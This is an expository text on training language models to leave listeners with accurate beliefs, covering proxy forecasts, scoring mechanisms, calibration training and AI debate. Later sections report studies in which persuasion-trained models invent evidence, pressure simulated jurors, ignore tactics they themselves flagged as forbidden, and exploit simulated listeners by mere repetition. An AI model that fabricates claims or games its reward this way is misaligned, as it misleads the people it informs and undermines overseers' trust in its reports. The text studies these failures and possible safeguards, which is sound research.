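A speaker trained on a proxy helps listeners whose credence is further from the supported probability than the proxy is, and harms those whose credence is nearer. If the evidence supports 70% and the proxy is 40%, bringing a listener from 20% to 40% improves her expected Brier score from 0.46 to 0.30, but bringing her from 50% to 40% worsens it from 0.25 to 0.30. The developer can't tell which listeners the speaker will help and which it will harm.

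Random errors in proxies do less harm in training than errors in the same direction. A model trained on squared error learns the average target among questions that look alike to it, so errors that are too high as often as too low cancel out. Real outcomes are an extreme case, because when the probability is 70%, a target of 0 or 1 is always far off, but the targets are right on average. An average of forecasters' estimates is much less noisy, but it may be biased in the same direction on every question of a given type, and more training data would not remove that bias.

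### Forecasters' averages

The simplest proxy is a group's average forecast. It relies on the forecasters knowing something and making largely independent mistakes. Suppose each forecaster is typically off by 20 percentage points, a squared error of 0.04. If their mistakes are independent, the average of 100 forecasters has a squared error of 0.0004. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the squared error is about 0.02, and adding more forecasters barely reduces it.

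Dai and colleagues tried using average human forecasts as a training signal. They collected 11,355 resolved questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket and trained a small model to correct larger models' probability estimates. On the test questions, the human average had a Brier score of 0.061, much better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.146. Some of that lead may come from later information, because the researchers used Polymarket prices from the whole time a question was open. Correcting Claude's forecasts with a model trained only on outcomes brought its score to 0.128, and adding human forecasts to the training brought it to 0.125. Across the four larger models in the main comparison, adding human forecasts improved the score by 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as scores varied between training runs.

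Human forecasts add little to training when thousands of outcomes are available. They would matter most when no outcomes are available, but then nobody can measure how much they help.

A developer might replace the human panel with a panel of models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's reasoning and forecast again. Log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481 when the three were different models with the same information, but it didn't improve when they were copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies may share the same errors. If the speaker is also a copy, the panel can't correct the mistakes they share.

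### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasters need a reason to work hard on a question that won't resolve in their lifetimes. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed and tested, gives them one:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into groups that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
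3. The organisers pay each forecaster more, the closer she comes to that median.

Suppose a forecaster is rewarded for matching the others' median. If she expects them to be capable and honest, her best guess at that median is her best guess at the truth. But the forecasters are rewarded equally for agreeing on any answer. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their forecasts match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by departing from the others. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, only 500 million is stable, provided that everyone who does the modelling expects the others who do it to reach the same answer.

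Karger and colleagues list other ways the method could fail. Forecasters may adjust for a bias they expect in the other group, do too little work, or collude with a friend there. They may also leave out something that only they know. Karger and colleagues propose large teams to address this last problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that nobody does is only 0.5%. But one person who finds it won't shift the team's median without convincing much of the team.

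Their first experiment used ten questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to be scored against the outcomes, against a panel of 17 superforecasters, or not at all. The table shows the accuracy of the median participant's central estimates (lower is better).

| Condition | Median error |
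|---|---|
| No accuracy reward | −0.34 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Scored against the outcomes | −0.53 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

The two scored groups did practically equally well, and both beat the unscored one. On a second measure, which used participants' whole range of estimates, the group scored against outcomes did somewhat better. Lehmann objects that this wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted the estimates of a panel they probably thought was better informed than they were. Two equally skilled groups predicting each other would have less reason to trust the estimates they were predicting.

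In the second experiment, the forecasts of two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters did predict each other. In the summer of 2020, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next, and how much each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the number. They ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But their pooled median for deaths in 2020 without new policies was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, and that year's deaths had already passed 316,000 by the end of September.

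Two independent teams of proven forecasters agreed closely about the policies, but their baseline forecast, the only part anyone could check, was far too low. Their agreement alone couldn't have revealed that error. The policy rankings may still be good, since they depend on differences between scenarios, and some later studies support parts of them. But a speaker trained on the 2021 figure as a proxy target would have led listeners to expect about a third of the deaths that occurred by September.

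**Self-resolving markets.** Prediction markets normally pay out when an event happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that closes without an event. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever she privately knows and states a probability. After each forecast the market ends with a fixed probability, and the last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the estimate from $q_0$ to $q$ receives

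$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

where $r$ is the final forecast. The last few traders get a flat fee, because someone forecasting just before the end could profit by misleading the person who sets $r$.

This is the accuracy gain under the log score, with $r$ in place of the outcome. A trader who moves the estimate from 50% to 70% earns 0.08 if the market ends at 70% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. The final forecaster's estimate is a reasonable stand-in for the outcome because she has seen the most information. The paper proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader expects to gain by departing from it if the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational, share a prior, hold pieces of information that are independent given the truth, and care only about the payment. Someone who wants the world to believe 40% could push the estimate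 there, and because no real outcome settles the payments, the others couldn't count on profiting by pushing it back.

Keynes compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) argues that traders in markets that resolve on their own prices will avoid this and take the question at face value, because it is the only thing they all have in common. In the paper's experiment, six people traded on markets that were identical except that half resolved on events and half on their own prices. Trading was similar in both, though the paper calls the study underpowered. A follow-up by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found practically the same average accuracy in both types of market.

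Peer prediction mechanisms pay people for answers that help to predict someone else's answer. Suppose half of all bridges are sound, and each inspector gets the right impression 80% of the time. An inspector whose impression is "sound" should expect a colleague to say "sound" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. So when she reports "sound", the organiser enters a 68% prediction for her and scores it against the colleague's report. When she reports "unsound", the organiser enters 32%. If her impression is "sound" and her colleague is honest, her expected Brier penalty is 0.22 for reporting truthfully and 0.35 for lying. The organiser must know the prior and the error rates, and everyone must agree on them.

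If all the inspectors always say "sound", each gets a penalty of only 0.10. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which paid online workers played a game of this type repeatedly and quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that earned them more. Workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The test favoured the flat fee, since telling the truth took no effort, but it still shows that people find and use this loophole.

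Mechanisms that pay for agreement can also penalize expertise. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine, so an expert paid for agreement does better by saying Florida. In another example, graders can judge essays by quality, which each grader has a 70% chance of assessing correctly, or by grammar, where the chance is 90%. Two graders agree 58% of the time on quality and 82% of the time on grammar, so paying for agreement rewards them for checking grammar. Kong and Schoenebeck propose rewarding experts both for their own answer and for predicting what less informed people will say. This relies on experts knowing the common mistakes.

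Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding honest reports that nobody can verify, and concludes that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Most are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay. Many experiments on one famous mechanism, the Bayesian Truth Serum, told participants that honesty would earn them the most. Telling people this made them more honest, but that doesn't show whether the mechanism itself works.

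### Consistency checks

A developer can also check a listener's credences for contradictions without asking anyone else. Her credence that the bridge will close for good by 2050 shouldn't exceed her credence that it will do so by 2100. If she gives 20% to closure by 2050 and 10% to closure by 2100, at least one number is wrong. The nearest consistent pair is 15% and 15%, so her squared errors must add up to at least 0.005.

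A consistency check assumes nothing about the truth, so it can't find an error that runs through all of a listener's beliefs. If she gives 40% to a claim and 60% to its opposite, she is consistent even when the evidence supports 70% for the claim. A speaker rewarded only for consistency could tell her to answer 50% to everything, which would also pass the check.

Consistency is more useful as a test than as a reward. In the 2025 work on open-ended forecasting, training a model on questions with known answers also made its long-term predictions more consistent. This is mild evidence that skills learned on near-term questions carry over to distant ones. Training the speaker on questions with known answers may therefore prepare it better for long-range advice than training it directly on a proxy.

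### When the forecasters disagree

All of these substitutes need a group of people whose judgment the developer trusts. The best-known attempt to assemble such a group on human extinction ended with two groups that gave very different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They forecast alone and then in teams, exchanged arguments, and could revise their numbers. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy, for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

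The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. They differed most on extinction caused by AI, which AI specialists gave a 3% probability by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Months of debate barely brought the two groups' estimates closer.

The institute called this lack of convergence puzzling, because rational people who share a prior and trust each other's reasoning should end up closer. These participants may have started from different priors about how often predictions of doom come true. They may also have doubted each other's competence. A superforecaster can suspect that people choose to study a danger because they already fear it, and a specialist can suspect that a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented technology. The tournament didn't settle which explanation was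 right. In either case, reciprocal scoring needs its participants to expect that diligent groups will reach the same answer, and these two groups did not.

Using either group's median as a proxy for the correct credence would settle the dispute by choosing which group to trust. If the superforecasters' median were the target, a speaker would have reason to talk an AI specialist down from 3% to 0.38%, and if the specialists' median were the target, to talk a superforecaster up from 0.38% to 3%. If 3% is right, a listener at 0.38% has an expected loss only 0.0007 higher than a listener at 3% under the Brier score, and 0.036 higher under the log score.

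Waiting for outcomes can't resolve the dispute either, because a developer can only train on a world where extinction hasn't happened. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who is asked for the probability that her firm will go bankrupt but is paid only if it survives, so her best answer is zero. A speaker rewarded only if humanity survives has the same reason to say that the risk of extinction is zero.

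*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for such questions because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring can measure whether each side understands the other. A speaker could use the results honestly by reporting each side's median forecast, who holds it and why the two differ, as long as the speaker's reward doesn't depend on the listener's credence on the question.

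### Facts and values in a policy dispute

In 2020, Americans argued about whether the federal government should require people to wear masks in public, a policy included in the second experiment of Karger, Monrad and colleagues. Outcomes could settle several of the claims people argue about when deciding whether there should be a mandate, but not the question itself.

| Part of the dispute | What a developer could score |
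|---|---|
| How many states already require masks? | The listener's credence against the public record |
| Will Congress pass a mandate this year? | Her credence against the outcome |
| How many deaths would a mandate prevent in 2020? | Her credence against a proxy only, since nobody can observe the same year with and without a mandate |
| Does preventing those deaths justify compelling people? | Nothing |

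Asking forecasters for the death toll if the government imposes a mask mandate, and if it doesn't, may not isolate the mandate's effect. Governments tend to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster who believes masks work could still predict more deaths with a mandate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues instead asked forecasters to suppose that the mandate took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. The forecasters expected about 30,000 fewer deaths in 2020 with the mandate.

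Suppose this estimate is the best available, and a speaker persuades two listeners to accept it. One would support a mandate that prevented at least 10,000 deaths. The other gives great weight to individual choice and would support it only if it prevented at least 100,000. So one ends up supporting the mandate and the other opposing it. The speaker has done equally well with both if the goal was accuracy, but has failed with one of them if the goal was a particular verdict.

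If moral questions have right answers, as some philosophers hold, the last row of the table resembles a question whose answer never arrives. A developer who used a panel of ethicists as a proxy for that answer could not test the panel the way one can test forecasters, on near-term questions before trusting them on distant ones, because there is no agreed moral outcome to test it against. The speaker would in effect be arguing for the panel's verdict. It is safer to leave the listener's view on the moral part out of the reward, so that the speaker gains nothing by changing it.

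The choice of which factual claims to score also depends on values. A speaker rewarded for listeners' accuracy about deaths, but not about lost income or loneliness, will spend the conversation on deaths. The listener may end up with accurate credences but hear only about the harms that one side cares about. Letting the listener choose the claims, or letting people from each side nominate the ones that matter to them, would reduce this bias.

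### False balance

Journalists use the term "false balance" for giving two sides equal room when the evidence strongly favours one. People may worry that a speaker trained to leave listeners with calibrated doubt will treat every question this way and talk listeners out of well-founded confidence.

A speaker who gave equal time to both sides of every question would do well on evenly balanced questions and badly on the rest. If a claim deserves 95% credence and the speaker moves a listener from 95% to 50%, the listener's expected Brier score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.25, a loss of about 0.20. Moving the listener from 50% to 95% on a claim that deserves 50% is equally bad.

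Milder false balance incurs a much smaller penalty. If a claim deserves 99.9% and the listener ends up at 95%, her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0024, even though she now gives the claim a one in twenty chance of being false instead of one in a thousand. The log score is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. It worsens by about 0.046 for the same shift, so it guards better against manufactured doubt about well-established facts.

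False balance can also enter through the training material. If the proxy is the average credence of a panel with nine members at 95% and one contrarian at 5%, the target is 86%. If the organisers instead invite equal numbers from each side, the target is 50%, and the speaker earns its full reward for bringing a well-informed listener down to 50%. Choosing only uncertain questions has a similar effect. A speaker trained only on claims that deserve a credence between 30% and 70% learns that moving confident people toward the middle usually raises its reward, and it could do the same to people who are confident about the shape of the Earth. Developers can guard against this by including plenty of nearly certain claims, along with questions where the confident listener is right and the best message leaves her credence unchanged.

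## Training a language model on its listeners' forecasts

Trivia questions avoid the problems of proxy targets because their answers are already known. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* uses them to train a speaker on the accuracy objective. The speaker writes a paragraph, a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to a question, and the speaker's reward is the log score of that forecast. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and tested it on human readers.

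### From a trivia question to a reward

The questions came from TriviaQA, a public collection. A larger model turned each one into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is." People often ask a model for an explanation before they face the question they need it for, and the training follows that order.

The model had to learn to state its confidence before a reward could improve those statements. For each of 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs from the original model. Claude 2, a larger model from Anthropic, merged them into one summary and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the paragraphs contained it. If a tanager was a bird in six paragraphs and a fish in two, the summary would call it a bird with about 75% confidence. The researchers then trained Llama 2 to write such summaries directly. At this stage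 its stated confidence reflected only its own consistency, so a mistake that appeared in all eight paragraphs would be stated as certain.

The answers enter at the next stage, reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward. This stage used 40,000 questions and needed a forecast for every paragraph the speaker tried. Collecting these forecasts from people would have been too slow and using Claude would have been too expensive, so the researchers had Claude forecast answers from 20,000 paragraphs, with instructions to ignore its own knowledge, and trained two small models to imitate it. One lists every answer that a paragraph offers to the question, and the other gives each one a probability.

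One test question asked what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the muffler for cars, invented for guns. The answer is the silencer. The trained speaker's paragraph favoured a wrong answer, giving a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A reader who adopted those probabilities would get a log score of −1.39. A comparison model, which the researchers had trained only to give right answers, stated that he invented the Maxim machine gun. A reader who believed that would give the silencer no chance. The researchers raised any probability below 0.0001 to that value, so this reader would score −9.2 instead of minus infinity.

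The full reward has a second term:

$$R = \ln \tilde f_y - \lambda\left|1-\sum_{y'}\tilde f_{y'}\right|$$

Here $\tilde f_y$ is the probability that the simulated reader gives to the right answer, and the sum runs over all the answers it found. The reader rates each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 100%, and the second term penalises any difference. Suppose two answers deserve 70% and 30%. An honest paragraph gets an average reward of −0.61. A paragraph that led the reader to give 100% to both would have a perfect log score, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ its reward would be −0.5, which is higher than the honest paragraph's. In general, inflating the total to $Z$ times its proper size raises the log score by at most $\ln Z$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda(Z-1)$. Since $\ln Z$ is never more than $Z-1$, inflation cannot raise the average reward for any $\lambda$ above 1.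 The researchers used $\lambda = 5$.

They also penalised the speaker for drifting from the model they started with. If training makes a paragraph 20 times as likely as it was under the starting model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30, which cancels the gain from raising the right answer's probability from 50% to about 67%. The simulated reader had learned from the starting model's paragraphs, so its forecasts are less trustworthy for very different text. Without the penalty, the speaker might find text that the simulated reader scores wrongly.

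### What the training achieved

The main measure was expected calibration error. It groups forecasts by the reader's confidence in the most likely answer, then averages across groups the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. The table gives accuracy and then calibration error, for which lower is better. Claude 2 did most of the reading and checking in every row except "human readers", where people did the reading.

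| Test | Trained only to be right | After the supervised stage | After training on readers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63%, 0.37 | 61%, 0.17 | 65%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 60%, 0.40 | 57%, 0.16 | 60%, 0.12 |
| Jeopardy (general knowledge) | 64%, 0.36 | 62%, 0.16 | 66%, 0.09 |
| SciQ (school and college science) | 56%, 0.44 | 55%, 0.31 | 57%, 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 38%, 0.62 | 39%, 0.39 | 39%, 0.34 |
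| Biographies | 40%, 0.60 | 44%, 0.30 | 47%, 0.27 |

The comparison model in the first column almost never hedged, so the researchers assumed that its simulated readers were 100% confident. Its calibration error on the question sets is therefore the share of wrong answers, and any model that hedged sensibly would have beaten it. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came from the supervised stage, before the speaker received any reward for a reader's accuracy. The reward then reduced the error from 0.17 to 0.11 and raised accuracy by nearly 4 points. On the science questions, the reward contributed almost half of the improvement.

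The calibration only partly carried over to new subjects. On BioASQ, the final model was right 39% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.34. If that error was all overconfidence, readers were on average about 73% sure of the model's answers.

The researchers also asked the model to write a paragraph about each of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on, and had Claude 2 check every claim against Wikipedia. Claude converted the model's hedges into probabilities using a table from a 1990 study of how people understand such words, in which "likely" means 75% and "possible" means 30%. The final model's claims were right more often than the comparison model's, but the researchers attributed the calibrated models' advantage partly to their vaguer claims. A biography made up of vague claims can score well on accuracy while telling the reader little.

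Calibration error cannot detect that problem, because it ignores resolution. The researchers acknowledge this and plot accuracy against stated confidence. The plot shows that the trained model's confidence varied widely and tracked its accuracy well on TriviaQA. They did not report the log score they had trained on, because some readers gave the right answer a probability of zero, which makes the score infinite. A Brier score would have stayed finite and included resolution.

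### Informing people without changing their minds

The human test covered 1,008 questions, with a paragraph from each of the three models. Each crowdworker saw the question, the correct answer and the paragraph, then reported how confident the paragraph would make a reader in its leading answer and whether that answer was correct. The researchers asked them to read literally and ignore what they already knew, because the study was about users who rely heavily on the model.

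The experiment showed that a model can learn to put its uncertainty into words that people decode correctly. That is necessary for leaving people with accurate beliefs, but it is harder to get someone who disagrees to accept the number. The experiment did not test this, because no reader held a belief that the paragraph had to change, and someone who reads "I estimate a 70% chance" can report 70% without believing it. In the bridge example, the listener at 90% and the listener at 20% would receive the same paragraph, and the reward would be the same whether or not either of them moved. Without an earlier credence for comparison, the experiment could not measure accuracy gain. Readers also could not reply or object.

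One advantage of the literal simulated reader is that it took "70%" to mean 70%, so training did not reward the speaker for shading its stated probability. A more lifelike reader would let training account for how people misread a paragraph, but it would also bring back the reward for shading.

Readers could disagree even when they read literally. When two crowdworkers rated the same paragraph from the final model, their confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation between crowdworkers and Claude was only 0.63. The researchers had dropped five of the 15 crowdworkers for agreeing too little with Claude, so ordinary readers would probably have differed from it more.

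### Later ways to train for calibrated speech

A method called LACIE, which Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal published in 2024, also trains a speaker on a simulated listener. The listener accepts or rejects each answer, and training favours right answers that it accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. The training affects tone and detail as well as explicit percentages, since all of these influence whether a listener accepts an answer. In a test with people, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones as before. However, because the listener can only accept or reject, the method resembles the single-threshold scores described earlier and shares their weakness.

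Other researchers have dropped the listener altogether. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its own confidence $q$. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of $q$, which is the earlier rule for open-ended forecasting questions with 1 added to every payment. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $q = p$, the expected reward is

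$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This grows with $p$, so the model does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and to state its confidence honestly. With the log score, the expected reward would instead be $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. On such a question the model would do better to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* could use the log score safely because it scores the probability given to the correct answer, so an absurd answer gives the speaker no advantage.

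Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and sometimes removed one or both. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, produced 63% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while their method produced 62% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the original model had a calibration error of 0.40. Ordinary training raised it to 0.46, and their method lowered it to 0.21.

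A confidence learned this way could supply the honest number that the remedy for shading requires.

In *ElicitationGPT* (2024), Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline scored free text by using a language model to compare it with a reference text and applying scoring rules to the result. They tested the method on students' peer reviews, comparing its scores with instructors' grades. A developer might use a similar method to score what listeners write after a conversation, without asking them for a percentage.

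### The same method with a verdict as the reward

A developer who has a speaker model, a frozen listener model and a reinforcement learning program can train for accuracy or for a verdict by changing only the reward formula. Cheng and You rewarded the speaker for a listener's final stance, and the persuaders they trained also did better against listener models they had not trained with. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* found that rewarding the speaker after every turn worked better than rewarding only the outcome. The training also taught the persuader to find out what the listener thought before arguing. This habit would be just as valuable under the accuracy objective, because the best message depends on what the listener already believes and why.

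*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined what else a speaker learns from a verdict reward. The study used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The speaker played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything it invented. A larger model played a juror and reported its credence in guilt after each of three messages. The reward was the juror's final credence minus its initial credence, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

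The most sceptical jurors started at 10%. The smaller of the two main speaker models raised their credence by 49 points on average before training, and by 86 points, to about 96%, after 100 training steps. A rational juror who knew how the prosecutor chose its arguments would have stayed at 10% on average. Over the same training, the number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six.

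Across 8,800 conversations, the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final credence included appeals to logic as well as misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change their mind. The reward did not distinguish honest arguments from the other tactics, so training could reinforce whichever the speaker happened to find first.

The accuracy objective would remove only part of this problem. If the evidence supports 70%, a speaker rewarded for accuracy has no reason to push a juror to 96%. But the reward depends only on the juror's final credence, so the speaker gets the same reward for raising a juror from 10% to 70% with invented evidence as with real evidence.

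### How closely simulated listeners match people

All these methods except that of Damani and colleagues depend on the simulated listener, which researchers have rarely compared with people in detail. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 conversations and judge whether the listener model's decisions were reasonable. The judges found that its beliefs generally moved in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount, but they did not report how their own beliefs would have changed.

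Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with people about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid" and recorded each person's agreement after every message. They sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups by how beliefs changed. Agreement shifted by an average of 4 points among the 44 people in the first group and 44 points among the 40 in the second. The second group shifted mostly early in the conversation, then drifted partway back.

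The average person in those conversations moved about 23 points, but few people moved by close to that amount. A training reward based on a simulated average listener can therefore be misleading. Suppose that credences behave like these opinions, that everyone starts at 50% and that the evidence supports 73%. A simulated listener who moves 23 points ends up exactly right. Among real listeners, half would end up near 54% and half near 94%, and their expected Brier score would improve on average by only a quarter as much as in the simulation.

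Moore and colleagues then compared three simulated listeners. The first was a language model simply instructed to play the person. The second was the same model given a description of related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that changes by fixed rules. A language model split each message into separate arguments, the network updated the listener's beliefs, and the model wrote the reply.

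| Test | Plain model | Model with related beliefs | Bayesian network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How human the listener seems, as rated by GPT-5.4 (0 to 100) | 65 | 64 | 81 | 80 |
| Gap in movement between arguments for and against the same claim | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.08 | not tested |
| Extra movement when the speaker only restates the claim | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.07 | not tested |
| Error in predicting a particular person's beliefs | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

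The third row compares GPT-5's arguments with a speaker that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The two listeners made from plain language models moved further after the repetition than after the arguments. For example, the plain listener stayed at 3% when GPT-5 argued that governments should have the right to censor the internet, but went to 92% after the repetition.

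The Bayesian network did better on most of these tests, but the evidence that it resembles people is weaker than these results suggest. A language model rated human likeness, and no person took the repetition test, so calling the network's resistance to repetition realistic assumes, plausibly, that people resist it too. The last row is the closest comparison with people. It measures how far a simulated listener was from a real person's later beliefs, and the "People" column gives the same error for another person with similar initial beliefs. The differences are tiny, and the test covered only one proposition. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal. Their propositions were also mostly matters of opinion, so the study doesn't show how well any simulated listener predicts people's credences in claims that can turn out true or false.

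### How a speaker can exploit a simulated listener

A speaker trained against the plain listener would have little reason to learn to argue. When Moore and colleagues ranked six speakers by how far they moved each simulated listener, a speaker that only repeated the claim came second with the plain listener, ahead of most of the leading commercial models. It came first with the listener that knew about related beliefs and last with the Bayesian network. Under an accuracy reward, a speaker could bring the plain listener to 92% on a claim that deserved 92% just by repeating it. The speaker would earn an almost perfect reward in simulation, even though a real listener might not move at all.

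Invented evidence is a more harmful shortcut, because it may work on people too. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026), Bozdag and colleagues found that persuaders they had trained came to rely on fabricated citations. In the Old Bailey experiment, Wei and colleagues used the same model as the juror and as the auditor that flagged invented claims. The model found more than six invented claims in a typical trial as the auditor but still ended up nearly certain of guilt as the juror, so the ability to spot inventions did not protect it when its task was to weigh arguments.

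The speaker may invent claims without detecting that they are false. Wei and colleagues collected false claims that speakers had made at different stages of training and asked each version of the speaker whether they were true. Later versions accepted more of them, and the speakers accepted more when asked in the middle of the trial than outside it. Training for persuasion therefore damaged the speaker's ability to tell what its evidence supports, which it needs to be accurate.

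### Safeguards

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to stop the models from inventing claims while still rewarding persuasion. Before training began, prompts that defined the forbidden tactics reduced their number per trial by 6% for the smaller speaker model and 14% for the larger one, but the effect faded as training went on. The models sometimes listed a tactic as forbidden in their written reasoning and then used it in the message that followed. They learned to recognise invented claims almost perfectly when taught to, but this hardly changed their behaviour.

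Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic the auditor found worked better. It reduced the number of tactics by 57% for the smaller speaker and 55% for the larger one, or by 72% and 60% if the speaker had first learned from honest arguments by a stronger model. Most of the reduction was in coercion, such as threats and pressure, while false and misleading claims were harder to remove. The penalty also made the speakers less persuasive. After 200 training steps with the penalty, the smaller speaker without the honest examples moved jurors only 27% further than before training.

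That last drawback may not matter much for the accuracy objective, which does not aim to move listeners' forecasts further. A bigger worry is that the penalty gives the speaker reason to avoid only the fabrications that the auditor catches. An auditor that can look up sources would therefore be safer than one that judges from the text alone.

A speaker that trains against many different listeners gains less by exploiting any one listener's quirks. The persuaders in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* succeeded with listener models they had not trained with, which suggests that they had learned more than one model's weaknesses. But language models share weaknesses, and both of the plain listeners that Moore and colleagues tested overreacted to repetition. The mix should therefore include listeners that work in different ways, such as the Bayesian network.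 A developer could also base the speaker's reward on the least accurate listener, so that misleading most of the listeners wouldn't raise its reward.

A developer can also screen listeners before using them in training. A bare repetition or an irrelevant remark should barely change a listener's forecast, and a made-up citation should change it less than one she can verify. Arguments for and against an evenly balanced claim should change it by about the same amount.

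Tests on people are the only check that doesn't rely on the simulation. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* used Claude's forecasts to choose its final model and tested it on human readers only afterward. A developer could instead have a few hundred people talk with the speaker at intervals during training and measure how much their accuracy improved. If the simulated reward kept rising while people's improvement stalled or shrank, the speaker would have begun to exploit the simulation, and the developer could go back to an earlier version. The drift penalty only slows this exploitation and can't show when it has started.

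None of these systems was trained with a reward based on the accuracy of people's beliefs after a conversation. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* and LACIE used models as listeners, Damani and colleagues used no listener, and the persuasion systems were rewarded for moving listeners toward an assigned side. Unpublished or less prominent work may have trained a model on the accuracy of human beliefs.

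In their political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift a listener's opinion. A developer could train a similar model to predict how much a reply would improve the accuracy of the listener's credence. Training it would require many conversations about questions with known answers, with each person's credence recorded before and after.

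## Which kinds of conversation have left people more accurate

Several experiments have scored people's answers before and after they heard an AI's arguments. No developer had trained these AIs to make listeners more accurate, so the experiments mainly show how much the format of a conversation affects accuracy. Most compare two formats. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a listener. In a consultancy, one AI argues a side assigned by the researchers. Both formats come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so the researchers call the listener a judge.

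### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both formats on 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 Americans as judges. Half held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

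A judge read a claim, said whether it was true, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, with the chance to ask questions, and answered again. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could not read the sources. The table covers 448 sessions in each format.

| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
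|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

These Brier scores compare a judge's confidence in the chosen answer with whether that answer was right. The judges initially scored slightly worse than if they had always said 50%. Debate improved accuracy by 0.041, while consultancy reduced it by 0.069.

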